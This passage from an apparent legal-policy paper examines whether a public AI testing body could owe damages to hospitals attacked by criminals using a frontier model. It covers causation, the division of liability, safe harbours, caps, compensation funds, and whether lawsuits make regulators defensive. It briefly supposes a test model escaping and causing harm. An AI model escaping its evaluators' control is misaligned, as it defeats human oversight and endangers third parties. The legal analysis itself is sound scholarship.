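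The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also requires intent for its main offences. It exempts lawfully authorised work by American intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, which could protect the NSA. CAISI is not such an agency, so its staff would need permission from the computers' owner or would have to show that they did not intend the intrusion. The exemption also does not cover a British body such as AISI, which matters if AISI's work reaches the computers of an American company such as GitHub.

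The British Act gives victims no claim for damages, while the American Act lets some victims sue the person responsible. However, the American Act does not clearly allow them to sue the federal government.

### Victims in other countries

An AI agent on the internet can easily damage a computer in another country. If AISI's test shut down a hospital in Boston, the hospital could try to sue the UK in an American court. Foreign governments are generally immune there, with an exception for injuries and property damage in the United States. American judges have read this exception narrowly. In *Doe v Ethiopia* (2017), a man living in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware. The court dismissed his claim because part of the wrongdoing had taken place abroad. The hospital's claim could fail for the same reason, because AISI's staff would have set up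 and run their test in London.

The Boston hospital could sue in London instead, where the British government has no foreign-state immunity. An English judge would normally apply the law of the place where the injury or damage occurred, so Massachusetts law might govern the case.

A Manchester hospital harmed by an American test could not use the Federal Tort Claims Act. It might be able to sue the United States in England, where judges let spyware victims sue Saudi Arabia in 2022 and Bahrain in 2024. The UK's State Immunity Act 1978 permits such claims only for death, personal injury or damage to tangible property, so patients' families would again be better placed than the hospital. Even if they won, they might struggle to collect, because a foreign government's property is usually separately immune from seizure.

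## How far liability would reach

Even if the hospitals and the patients' families persuade a judge that the silent institute owed them a duty of care and breached it, they must still prove that a warning would have prevented their losses. The law also restricts which losses they can recover and from whom. An evaluator could therefore owe anything from nothing to most of the damages, whether its fault was serious or slight.

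### Whether a warning would have changed anything

The developer already knew about the flaw when it released the model, so a second, firmer message might have made no difference. The claimants could look for evidence to the contrary, such as an earlier release the developer postponed after a similar message, but they would do better to focus on the warning the hospitals never received.

Like Woodcock, each hospital would then have to prove what it would have done. In *McWilliams v Arrol* (1962), a steel erector fell to his death at a site where his employer had no safety belts. The House of Lords rejected his widow's claim because he had hardly ever worn a belt and would probably not have worn one that day. A hospital that took four months to install its last urgent security update would have a similar problem.

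English courts require less proof of causation when the outcome depended on what somebody else would have done. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), careless solicitors deprived a company of the chance to negotiate a better deal. The company had to prove only a real chance that the other side would have agreed, not that it probably would have, and a court could then put a value on that chance. A hospital could similarly argue that the institute's silence deprived it of a chance of emergency help from the health service's engineers. But judges have mostly made such awards for financial losses, and to recover those the hospital would first need to show that the institute had assumed responsibility towards it.

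American courts often give claimants more help. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the "heeding presumption", under which a judge lets a jury assume that people would have followed a proper warning. It is uncertain whether a court would extend this to a public evaluator. *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998) is more useful, because the government was the defendant. A naval hospital gave a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. Nobody could be sure that the overdose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. The appeals court upheld the judgment against the government. It reasoned that giving an overdose is careless because it makes such harm more likely, and that such harm had followed.

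The institute could also argue that the criminals would simply have used another model. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that other companies would soon match Anthropic's newest model at hacking, and that Chinese open-source models would do so within 18 months. If he was right, keeping one model off the market would have protected the hospitals only temporarily. The hospitals would have to show that they would have used that time to repair their software. If several equally capable models were already on sale, the claim over the release would probably fail, although a warning about the flaw in the hospitals' software might still have helped.

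All this assumes the hospitals can identify the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs of what users did. If it publishes the model's weights, criminals can run a copy privately and leave no such record. As Ramakrishnan points out, the need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier kind of release. The institute's test report might partly make up for the missing logs if it described an unusual method of attack that investigators later found in the hospitals' systems.

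### A 40 per cent chance of preventing the harm

A judge deciding on the balance of probabilities treats whatever is more likely than not as certain. A hospital therefore recovers nothing if there was a 40 per cent chance that a warning would have saved it, but recovers full damages if the chance was 51 per cent.

The probability of a whole claim can be below 50 per cent even when each step in it is likely. Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that a hospital would have acted on a warning, a 70 per cent chance that it would have finished in time, and an 80 per cent chance that the criminals had no other suitable model. If these chances are independent, the probability of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 39 per cent. A judge who treated each likely fact as certain would find for the hospital, but a judge who considered only the combined probability would not. Lawyers have argued for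 decades over which approach is right.

The leading English case on lost chances is the House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). A doctor wrongly told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. His chance of surviving free of the disease for ten years fell from 42 to 25 per cent. By three votes to two, the judges refused to compensate him for the lost chance, according to Litigation Letter's *Loss of chance in clinical negligence*. He would probably not have survived for ten years even with prompt treatment, so he could not prove that the doctor's mistake had deprived him of that outcome.

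Lord Nicholls, dissenting, called it "irrational and indefensible" to compensate a patient who loses a 55 per cent chance of recovery but not one who loses a 45 per cent chance. He also thought it wrong that people can get damages for lost financial opportunities but not for lost chances of life. The majority replied that paying for possible harm would change the law so radically that Parliament should decide. Such a change could also hurt some claimants, because a patient who lost a 60 per cent chance might then receive 60 per cent of the damages instead of all of them.

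The rule produces odd results when one failure affects several victims. Suppose each of the five hospitals lost £8 million and had an independent 40 per cent chance of being saved by a warning. On average, a warning would have saved two hospitals and £16 million, and there is a 92 per cent chance that it would have saved at least one. Yet no hospital can prove that a warning would have saved it, so the institute pays nothing. If each hospital's chance had been 60 per cent, the institute would owe the full £40 million, although a warning would on average have saved only three hospitals.

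### Whether the criminals break the chain

The institute would also blame the criminals, and *Lamb v Camden* (1981) supports that argument. Council contractors broke a water main and damaged a house so badly that the tenant moved out. Squatters then wrecked the interior. The council had to pay for the water damage but not for what the squatters did.

*Stansbie v Troman* (1948) illustrates the exception for defendants whose job was to guard against the crime. A decorator working alone in a house went out for two hours to fetch wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief took a diamond bracelet, and the decorator had to pay for it. Similarly, if the institute had a duty to warn hospitals about criminals using the model, the fact that criminals used it would hardly excuse a failure to warn. The crime is therefore a strong argument against recognising a duty, but a much weaker argument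 against liability once a court has recognised one.

According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, American courts now tend to let a third party's misuse block a claim only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. An evaluator that has written a report on how criminals could misuse a model cannot plausibly claim that such misuse was unforeseeable. Some courts have nevertheless relied on policy grounds to protect gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, and they could do the same for AI.

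### An indefinite number of victims

Judges also worry about where liability would end. In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven certified the accounts of a New York rubber importer and gave it 32 copies to show to lenders and others. The importer was insolvent. A finance company relied on the certificate and lost money it lent to the importer. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Chief Judge Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

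This objection is to open-ended liability, which is different from large liability. An airline may owe damages to 300 families after a crash, but it is clear who was on board. A physical accident usually harms a limited number of people in a limited area, whereas any number of people can lose money by relying on a careless statement.

Courts therefore treat financial loss more cautiously than injury or property damage. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), builders cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the spoiled metal and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It could not recover £1,767 in profit on the metal it would have processed during the rest of the power cut, because that loss did not result from damage to its property. The same rule would limit the hospitals' claim for computers that were unavailable but undamaged.

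General-purpose models weaken this distinction, because a cyberattack can injure patients in many countries at once. They also have an enormous range of uses. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) imagines a world of apes where someone discovers and sells spring water that gives human intelligence. Ball doubts that the seller should be held responsible for everything the customers then do. Since nearly all human activity involves intelligence, he thinks it would be hard to say which misuses a developer could not have foreseen.

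A public scientific body has already won an English case with some of these features. In 1992, the British Geological Survey tested well water in Bangladesh for various toxic substances, but not for arsenic. Binod Sutradhar, a villager whose water contained arsenic, sued the Survey's parent body, arguing that the Survey's report had led the authorities to think the water was safe. In *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006), the House of Lords dismissed his claim without a trial because the Survey had no control over the water supply and had not undertaken to protect the people who drank from the wells. His injury was physical, so courts' general caution about financial loss does not explain the result. An evaluator sued for failing to test for attacks on hospitals would rely heavily on this case.

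The hospitals could answer that their claim concerns one finding about one kind of software. A court could define the class well enough by limiting the duty to organisations that the institute knew were running that software, and to attacks in the months before a patch became available. The limit would be much harder to draw if the institute had found only that the model was good at hacking in general.

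Ramakrishnan would let victims recover financial losses from a developer when its model acts much as a serious human wrongdoer would, for example by stealing on its own initiative. Applied by analogy to an institute, the proposal would help hospitals damaged by a test model that escaped. It would help them less if human criminals directed the attack.

### Who pays the £40 million

This example of how the bill might be divided assumes that the hospitals can recover all of their £40 million, and it leaves out legal costs and the families' claims. A judge puts 80 per cent of the fault on the developer and 20 per cent on the institute, so the developer's share is £32 million and the institute's is £8 million. The developer has only £10 million, and nobody can find the criminals.

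The usual English rule is joint liability. The hospitals may collect the whole £40 million from either defendant, and a defendant that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the other. If the hospitals collect the full amount from the institute, the institute can recover only £10 million from the developer. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the hospitals bear any part of the developer's share that it cannot pay.

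| Rule | Developer pays | Taxpayers pay through the institute | Hospitals bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | £10 million | £30 million | Nothing |
| Proportionate liability | £10 million | £8 million | £22 million |
| Institute owes no duty | £10 million | Nothing | £30 million |

Under joint liability, taxpayers would still pay £30 million even if the judge found the institute only 1 per cent at fault. Ball complains that claimants sue whoever has the most money rather than whoever is most to blame. He has large AI developers in mind, but his complaint also applies to governments, which have more money than almost any other defendant.

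If all five hospitals belong to the National Health Service, however, the public bears £30 million under every rule in the table. The choice of rule therefore matters mainly to private hospitals and the families of patients who died.

The case for joint liability is that somebody must bear the loss when a developer runs out of money, and a careless institute deserves to bear it more than an innocent victim does. The case against it is that a small testing body would in effect insure the companies it tests. Australian states generally compromise by using proportionate liability for financial loss and property damage while keeping joint liability for personal injury. In the hospital example, this would fully protect the families while limiting what taxpayers owe the hospitals.

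Under proportionate liability, victims recover even less if the judge also assigns a share of the fault to the criminals, as the judge in the Sutherland Springs case did with the gunman. Suppose the criminals were 50 per cent at fault, the developer 40 per cent and the institute 10 per cent. The institute would pay £4 million. The developer would owe £16 million but pay only £10 million. The hospitals would bear the remaining £26 million.

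Under California's AB 316, a developer could still blame an evaluator that kept quiet. According to DLA Piper (2025), the law stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and point to other people's fault.

Van der Merwe and colleagues note that damages cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harm beyond what it can pay. A developer with £10 million loses the same amount whether an attack costs £40 million or £400 million. The leading developers have far more than £10 million, but even a company worth £10 billion could not pay for a £40 billion disaster.

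### How official approval can protect the developer

Official approval does not normally excuse a careless company. American courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. English judges take a similar view of some public permissions. In *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014), the Supreme Court held that planning permission for a speedway stadium did not defeat the neighbours' claim over its noise.

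Approval can have a much greater effect in the United States if Congress overrides state law (pre-emption). In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's coronary artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter after a full review, and the statute barred states from adding their own safety requirements. The US Supreme Court held that this also barred negligence claims under state law. But in *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed a claim over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared because it resembled an existing device. A full review took about 1,200 hours on average, while this kind of clearance took about 20.

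CAISSI's voluntary tests give developers no protection of this kind. A federal licence might, depending on how Congress worded the statute. Under the original FRONTIER Act, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Ordinary negligence law is not new, so a developer would struggle to use that clause against the families.

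Saxena reports that a broader draft from the same sponsors would impose a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models, while preserving general statutes on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Negligence is mostly judge-made law and is not among the laws listed as preserved, so a developer could argue that Congress meant to block negligence claims over model training. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan. However, Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

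An early version of California's SB 813 would have let private organisations certify models and would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Pillsbury called this a "certification shield", but it would have protected developers less than the name suggests, because claimants could have rebutted the presumption with evidence and have to prove carelessness in any case. The legislature removed the presumption, and the final law makes an audit only one piece of evidence. Under that law, failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make anyone liable.

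Ball proposes stronger protection. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose to join. Certified developers would have a safe harbour, meaning that people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could not sue its developer. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, an online essay about the plan, gives the details. The certifying body would audit developers every year and could withdraw the protection. A developer would lose it for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and would remain liable if its model escaped and caused harm.

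Ball argues that telephone and electricity companies do not pay for their customers' crimes, and that only about half of the money awarded in American injury litigation reaches victims. He also worries that one bad ruling could set the industry back. These are reasonable arguments against relying on lawsuits alone to make AI safe, but they do not address whom the families in the hospital example could sue. Criminals misused the model, so a certified developer would be protected unless its partial fix amounted to gross negligence. If the institute owes no duty and the certifier has immunity, as verifiers would under the FRONTIER Act, the victims recover nothing from anyone they can find.

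If the institute owes a duty, the developer's safe harbour could cost taxpayers more. In England a defendant can claim a contribution only from somebody who is also liable for the damage. A protected developer is not liable, so under joint liability the institute would pay the whole £40 million instead of £30 million. Under proportionate liability it might still pay £8 million, leaving the hospitals to bear the other £32 million. A legislature that protects developers therefore needs to settle the evaluator's liability in the same statute.

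Ball suggests that the protection could weaken or end above some level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. The hospital attack cost far less. *Liability for Misuse of Models* argues for a limit of about two to three times $23.8 million, the median among very large American injury verdicts, which would put the hospitals' loss close to the limit. The paper would also require developers to carry insurance, and certifiers to put down deposits that they could forfeit and that could help compensate victims. These changes would meet much of the objection to the safe harbour if the deposits were large enough.

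### Caps, compensation funds and state backing

A cap limits what a defendant pays for one incident. If Parliament capped the institute's liability at £20 million, the hospitals would collect £30 million under joint liability, including the developer's £10 million, and bear the rest of their losses. A cap deals with Cardozo's worry about an indefinite amount but not with his worry about an indefinite class. If 10,000 businesses shared the same £20 million, each would receive £2,000 on average. A statute could reduce this problem by requiring that injured people be paid first.

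The best-known model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for American nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that a cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage an accident can do. They think a similar cap could encourage AI developers to accept strict safety certification. It would have to come with compulsory insurance, because a developer with £10 million could not pay damages anywhere near a £1 billion cap.

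A compensation fund pays victims without making them prove that anyone was careless. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. Ball cites estimates that such schemes deliver about 85 per cent of their money to victims. The government could finance a fund for AI with a levy on developers. If attacks like the one on the hospitals cost £40 million every two years, ten developers would each pay £2 million a year on average. Careful developers would subsidise careless ones unless the levy reflected each company's safety record.

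A fund would avoid arguments about duty and fault, but not every argument about causation. If it covered only attacks that used AI, a hospital would still have to show that AI was involved, which is often difficult. Ramakrishnan doubts that a state compensation scheme should be limited to injuries caused by AI. A fund for all serious cyberattacks on hospitals would be simpler to run, though AI developers could fairly object to paying for attacks that didn't involve their models.

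Governments can also back private insurance. After an IRA bomb devastated part of the City of London in 1992, insurers began to withdraw cover for terrorism. The industry and the government set up Pool Re the next year. Insurers pay premiums into it, and the Treasury covers the losses if the money runs out. Under a similar scheme for AI, developers would have to buy insurance up to a fixed amount, and the state would pay for larger losses in return for a fee. If the fee was too low, taxpayers would subsidise the riskiest releases. The criminals who attacked the hospitals may only have wanted a ransom, and Pool Re does not cover crime committed for profit, so Parliament would also have to decide whether the AI scheme should.

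## Whether liability makes public bodies defensive

The threat of damages can change how an evaluator works before anyone sues it. Opponents of liability predict defensive behaviour, which lawyers also call the chilling effect, where officials make decisions to avoid being sued rather than to serve the public. Norton (2018), in *Is "Defensive Practice" Defensible?*, describes the opposite prediction, that liability makes officials more prudent and raises the standard of their work. If the first prediction is correct, a right to sue AISI for its silence could make hospitals less safe.

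### How judges have used the argument

Peter Sutcliffe murdered 13 women in northern England between 1975 and 1980. The police interviewed him nine times during the hunt and let him go each time. The mother of Jacqueline Hill, a student who was his last victim, sued the police for not catching him sooner.

The claimant in *Hill v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (1988) lost in the House of Lords, partly on grounds of public policy. Lord Keith assumed that the police already did their best, so the threat of liability would hardly make them more careful. He said only that he could not exclude the possibility that it would instead lead them to investigate crime in a "detrimentally defensive frame of mind".

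Twenty years later, in the House of Lords' *Chief Constable of the Hertfordshire Police v Van Colle*, Lord Hope explained how liability might make police defensive. An officer may be unconvinced by evidence that a judge might later find convincing. If she can be sued for getting this wrong, she has a reason to treat every report as true. An evaluator with an ambiguous test result is in much the same position. Another judge in the case admitted that the rule would leave some people who had very good reason to complain about the police without a remedy in negligence.

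Judges have since become more doubtful of this argument. *Getting Defensive About Police Negligence* (McIvor, 2010) cites Lord Steyn's 2005 remark that public functions now call for "a more sceptical approach", which undermines Lord Keith's assumption that the police already make their best efforts. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada let suspects sue the police for careless investigations because it saw no good evidence that liability would make officers timid. In *Michael*, Lord Toulson said that judges could not know how liability would affect police operations, and that the only certain effect was the financial cost.

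English judges would now reject the hospitals' claim mainly because of the omissions rule, and would not need the argument that liability makes public bodies defensive. That argument matters more to Parliament, which would have to decide whether people can sue the AI regulator that MPs have proposed.

### Why officials might be too cautious

In *State Liability*, the law and economics scholars De Mot and Faure show why uncertainty about the law can make people overcautious. In their example, four units of precaution cost €400 and leave expected accident costs of €2,300. Four units is the right amount because the total, €2,700, is lower than for any other amount of precaution.

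If a court mistakenly demands five units of care, someone who takes four must also pay for the accidents, which brings their total cost to €2,700. Taking five costs only €500. If the court mistakenly accepts three units, taking three rather than four saves just €100. People who do not know which mistake a court will make therefore have a much stronger reason to take too much care than too little.

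A private company has some reason to stop there, because it pays for its own precautions. Public officials often impose the cost of precautions on others. If a safety inspector demands another month of checks, the company she is inspecting pays for them, and if an AI regulator delays a release, the developer bears the cost. Officials also get little credit for allowing a useful product onto the market or for preventing an attack that nobody hears about, but they can expect plenty of blame after a disaster.

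The economist Hans-Bernd Schäfer doubts that liability affects governments in this way, because politicians care mainly about re-election and a court may not rule until years after they have left office. De Mot and Faure reply that career officials stay longer and care about their agency's budget and reputation. Schäfer's argument also weakens the claim that liability makes officials defensive, since damages too remote to make them careful are probably too remote to have that effect either.

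### How lawsuits could distort AI testing

Suppose the institute in the hospital example can delay a release, and its test gives an alarming result. Releasing the model now would carry a 25 per cent chance of the £40 million attack. A one-month delay would allow a full repair but cost the developer £6 million in lost sales. The expected cost of staying silent is £10 million, which is more than the £6 million cost of a delay, so the institute should delay.

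The table shows what the institute would expect to pay under different rules. It assumes that anyone with a right to sue wins full damages, and that the developer can sue only if the danger turns out not to have been real.

| Who can sue | The institute stays silent | It delays the release | It never tested the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| The hospitals, for silence | £10 million | £0 | £0 |
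| The developer, for an unnecessary delay | £0 | £4.5 million | £0 |
| Both | £10 million | £4.5 million | £0 |

If only the hospitals can sue, the institute saves money by delaying the release. Delay is the right choice here, but the institute would still delay if the chance of an attack were 1 per cent, when silence would cost society only £400,000 on average. A body that can be sued only for silence will also warn about nearly everything, and hospitals that receive weekly alerts will stop reading them.

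If only the developer can sue, the institute saves money by staying silent, even though this is the worse choice for society.

Letting both sides sue nearly corrects the problem. The institute would then delay whenever the chance of an attack was above about 13 per cent, close to the ideal threshold of 15 per cent. But liability that depends on what an evaluator knew gives it a reason not to test, and the institute could avoid every claim by never testing the model.

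Officials care about more than their budgets, and an evaluator that stopped testing would soon lose its funding. Staff would be more likely to avoid particular tests, such as those that would show exactly which organisations were at risk, or to write vague conclusions, than to stop testing altogether. A legislature could respond by making some tests compulsory. A court could also ask what the evaluator ought to have known, as judges do under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

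### What the evidence shows

There is little research on whether liability makes public bodies defensive. *Public Authority Liability and the Chilling Effect* (De Mot and Faure, 2014) reports that some studies seem to confirm this chilling effect and others do not find it. It attributes the conflicting results partly to the lack of a theory about what causes defensive behaviour. De Mot and Faure's draft *State Liability* also cites a 1999 book by Basil Markesinis and colleagues, who dismissed the effect as "just speculation".

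Studies of emergency services and local councils in Britain and Ireland give little support to the argument that liability makes public bodies defensive. After the Hampshire fire authority had to pay for turning off the sprinklers, John Hartshorne, Nicholas Smith and Rosemarie Everton studied the effect of liability on the fire service, and in 2000 they reported little sign of defensive firefighting. Simon Halliday, Jonathan Ilan and Colin Scott (2011) studied how local road authorities in Scotland and Ireland managed the risk of being sued. They found that the authorities responded in different ways, including with better inspections and records, and did not simply become defensive.

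These findings may not carry over to AI. Councils handle many similar claims about potholes and pavements, so they can learn what courts expect. An AI evaluator might face one very large claim in ten years, with no earlier case to guide it. Under De Mot and Faure's theory, that uncertainty would make its staff more defensive than road engineers.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, examined the liability of public bodies more generally between 2008 and 2010. It first proposed that people harmed by a distinctively public activity should have to prove "serious fault", but dropped the idea after the government and many others objected. It also found that nobody kept adequate figures on how much compensation public bodies paid, and urged the government to publish them. Without such figures, claims about the burden of lawsuits are hard to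 check. The Commission's work gives Parliament little evidence about how AI testers would behave, but it suggests that any new right to sue should come with a duty to publish what it costs.

Financial supervisors resemble an AI regulator more closely, because they hold confidential information about private firms and have to decide when to intervene. In 2009 the Dutch legal scholar Robert Dijkstra asked whether liability leads them to "defensive conduct" or "careful supervision". In 2012 the Netherlands limited the liability of its central bank and its markets regulator to deliberate or grossly careless failures. Comparing how the two bodies behaved before and after that change would not settle the question, because the financial crisis had also changed how they worked.

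The best evidence of a chilling effect on government employees comes from American military hospitals. Active-duty soldiers cannot sue over careless treatment there, but their families can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) compared the two groups' treatment, and also studied what changed when some base hospitals closed and patients had to go elsewhere. They found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by 5 per cent, without measurable harm to patients.

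The families' claims are against the government rather than the doctors, so the study suggests that employees can become more cautious even when their employer pays the damages. The effect was modest, though, and it involved extra treatment. The equivalent for an AI evaluator would be extra testing, which might be wasteful but could also uncover a problem. The study is much weaker evidence on whether an evaluator would hide a finding or avoid a test.

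### The L'Aquila prosecution

Criminal charges could frighten officials more than damages do, because a public employer can pay an official's damages, but the official would have to serve any prison sentence personally. Joanna Schwartz (2014) found that governments paid about 99.98 per cent of the money plaintiffs recovered in American civil-rights cases against the police.

In early 2009, months of small tremors worried people in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. On 31 March, Italy's civil protection agency held a roughly hour-long meeting of experts there. Shortly before it began, the agency's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. This was scientifically wrong. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives said that some victims would normally have gone outside after a strong tremor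 but had stayed indoors because of the official reassurance.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter for assessing the earthquake risk superficially and giving misleading reassurance. He sentenced each of them to six years in prison. News reports often said wrongly that the judge had punished them for failing to predict the earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that result in 2015.

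After the L'Aquila convictions, the physicist Luciano Maiani resigned as head of the national commission on major risks, saying that its members could not work calmly under such conditions. In January 2013, after a moderate earthquake in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, officials passed on a warning of possible further shocks. Thousands of people spent the night outside, but no large earthquake followed. Many Italians blamed the convictions for this caution. That is plausible, but officials who remembered the 309 deaths at L'Aquila might have done the same without any prosecution.

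The case is most relevant to an AI evaluator in the position of the institute that wrongly reassured the hospitals. The scientists were acquitted largely because the appeal judges did not hold them responsible for what De Bernardinis had told the public. An evaluator's technical staff would therefore want to approve any public statement about their results, or at least keep a record of what they had concluded.

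### The Japanese health official

Akihito Matsumura was in charge of blood products at Japan's health ministry in the mid-1980s, when well over a thousand people with haemophilia caught HIV from contaminated products. By early 1986 safer, heat-treated products were available, but he did not make sure companies withdrew the unheated ones. That April a hospital in Osaka gave one to a patient with liver disease, who later died of AIDS.

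In 2001 a court in Tokyo convicted Matsumura of causing the death through professional negligence and gave him a one-year suspended sentence. It acquitted him over another patient, who had received unheated products in 1985, when the danger was less clear. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2008. It reasoned that doctors and patients could not easily have recognised the danger, so people whose job was to prevent harm from medicines had to act. That included urging companies to stop selling and recall the products, as well as using formal powers.

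Much of that reasoning could apply to AISI, but Matsumura's ministry also had legal powers over the companies.

Japan's later vaccine policy shows how harmful official caution can be. In June 2013 the health ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer, after reports that girls had suffered chronic pain. Coverage fell from about 70 per cent of girls to less than 1 per cent. The ministry did not fully resume its recommendation until 2022. Kate Simms and colleagues (2020) estimated that the low coverage between 2013 and 2019 would eventually cause at least 5,000 additional deaths.

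People who write about Japanese vaccine policy often link the ministry's caution to the blood scandal and to earlier lawsuits over vaccine injuries. But nobody has isolated the effect of Matsumura's conviction, and alarming news coverage also put direct pressure on the ministry in 2013. No official appears to have been charged over the deaths that the pause may cause.

### Immunity except for bad faith

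The simplest way to prevent defensive behaviour is to ban most claims. Nobody can recover damages from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for what it does or fails to do as a regulator, unless it acted in bad faith or breached the Human Rights Act. The Basel Core Principles, an international standard for banking supervision, also say that the law should protect supervisors who act in good faith, including against the cost of defending lawsuits.

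Bad faith is very hard to prove. After the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in 1991, its liquidators accused the Bank of England of knowingly failing in its duty to supervise it. They dropped the case in November 2005, nearly two years into the trial.

A regulator that is immune from liability still faces inquiries, complaints and criticism from politicians. The investment firm London Capital & Finance collapsed in January 2019, owing about 11,600 people £237 million. An independent investigation by Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge, severely criticised the Financial Conduct Authority's supervision of the firm. The government then set up a scheme that paid many investors 80 per cent of their losses, up to £68,000 each. Ministers chose to make these payments, and people harmed by a later failure might get nothing.

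Immunity would put an AI evaluator in the first row of the payoff table, where staff have no financial reason to prefer silence, delay or ignorance. The outcome would then depend on their professionalism and how closely they were supervised. The case for immunity is reasonable where staff have to judge whether a warning would do more harm than good, but weak where an engineer leaves a dangerous test connected to the internet. Parliament could limit immunity to the first kind of mistake.

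### Liability only for gross fault

A compromise is to make a public body pay only for extreme carelessness. France requires proof of gross fault in claims over banking supervision, although ordinary fault was enough in the contaminated-blood case. In the *Kechichian* case of 2001, the Conseil d'Etat found that banking supervisors had committed a gross fault, but made the state pay only a tenth of the depositor's loss.

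This rule allows officials honest mistakes but still punishes the worst failures. It would give an evaluator a good reason to read its own test reports, but little reason to improve from mediocre to good. Its effect also depends on whether officials can tell in advance what will count as gross. An ordinary mistake can look like an extreme one after patients have died in five hospitals.

Australian states have tried something similar by lowering the standard of care for public authorities. Bell-James and Barker (2016), in *Confusion Confounded*, complain that the states' provisions differ widely, depart from the proposals on which they were based and create new uncertainty. That matters because officials become defensive when the law is uncertain.

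Clear minimum duties could reduce the uncertainty. In a 2011 paper that De Mot and Faure (2016) discuss, Gerrit De Geest argues that officials who must balance several public interests should have discretion within well-defined limits. De Mot and Faure's *Discretion and the Economics of Defensive Behaviour by Public Bodies* compares England, France and Germany and finds that existing law partly follows this approach. Courts there mostly grant immunity when a decision involves great uncertainty, but they often refuse it when the law spells out exactly what an official must do, or when no reasonable official could have made the decision. English law fits the approach less closely than French and German law.

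### Duties to decide and record

Parliament could also impose duties on the evaluator without giving anyone a right to damages. For example, a statute could require a senior official to decide within 72 hours of a serious finding whether to warn the people at risk. The official would have to record the reasons, set a date to review the decision, and send the record to an independent commissioner.

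Such a duty would address the worst kind of silence, in which nobody considers the hospitals. It would not push officials towards needless warnings, because a well-reasoned decision to wait would satisfy the law.

The weakness is that officials could copy the same reasons into every file. Hospitals that knew nothing of the finding could not object, so the commissioner would need access to the test results and enough technical staff to question them. Unless lawmakers want breaches to create liability, an American version would also have to state clearly that a breach gives no right to damages. Otherwise a missed deadline could take the case outside the discretionary function exception, as the missing test data did in *Berkovitz*.

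### The duty-of-candour bill

Britain is close to adopting a law that would punish officials for dishonesty rather than carelessness. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool supporters died. The police blamed the fans for mistakes the police had made.

The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a dispute over the intelligence services had delayed it. The government agreed that the intelligence services would also owe a duty of candour, with a "secure process" for sensitive information, according to AP (2026). In the main House of Lords debate on 1 September, Alton (2026), in *The Hillsborough Bill*, hoped the bill would end a familiar pattern of "deflection, cover-ups and concealment". The bill was still before Parliament in late November, when the latest text was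 a Lords version dated 21 October, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026).

The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the version that left the Commons. Public bodies and officials would have to tell an inquiry or coroner, unprompted, if they thought they had relevant information, and then supply whatever the investigation required, subject to exemptions for sensitive material. Failing to comply could be a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in the original bill. Somers-Joce (2025), in *A New Chapter for Governmental Candour?*, points out that this duty generally applies earlier than existing disclosure duties.

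If patients died after AISI had kept quiet about a model, AISI would have to come forward with its test results. According to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, the same duty could extend to private companies, including those that provide services under a direct contract with a public authority. A laboratory that ran tests for AISI, or a developer whose model the health service had bought, might therefore have to come forward too.

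The candour duty would give AISI staff an indirect reason to warn the hospitals before the attack, because they would know that an inquiry might read their emails, but it would not require AISI to give a warning. It could also lead staff to write less down, which is one reason to combine it with a duty to record decisions.

Two new offences could affect an evaluator more directly. Under one, officials could be guilty of misleading the public if they did so intentionally or recklessly, and knew or should have known that their conduct was seriously improper. An honest mistake in a press release would not meet that test, but declaring a model safe just after reading the opposite in a test report probably would.

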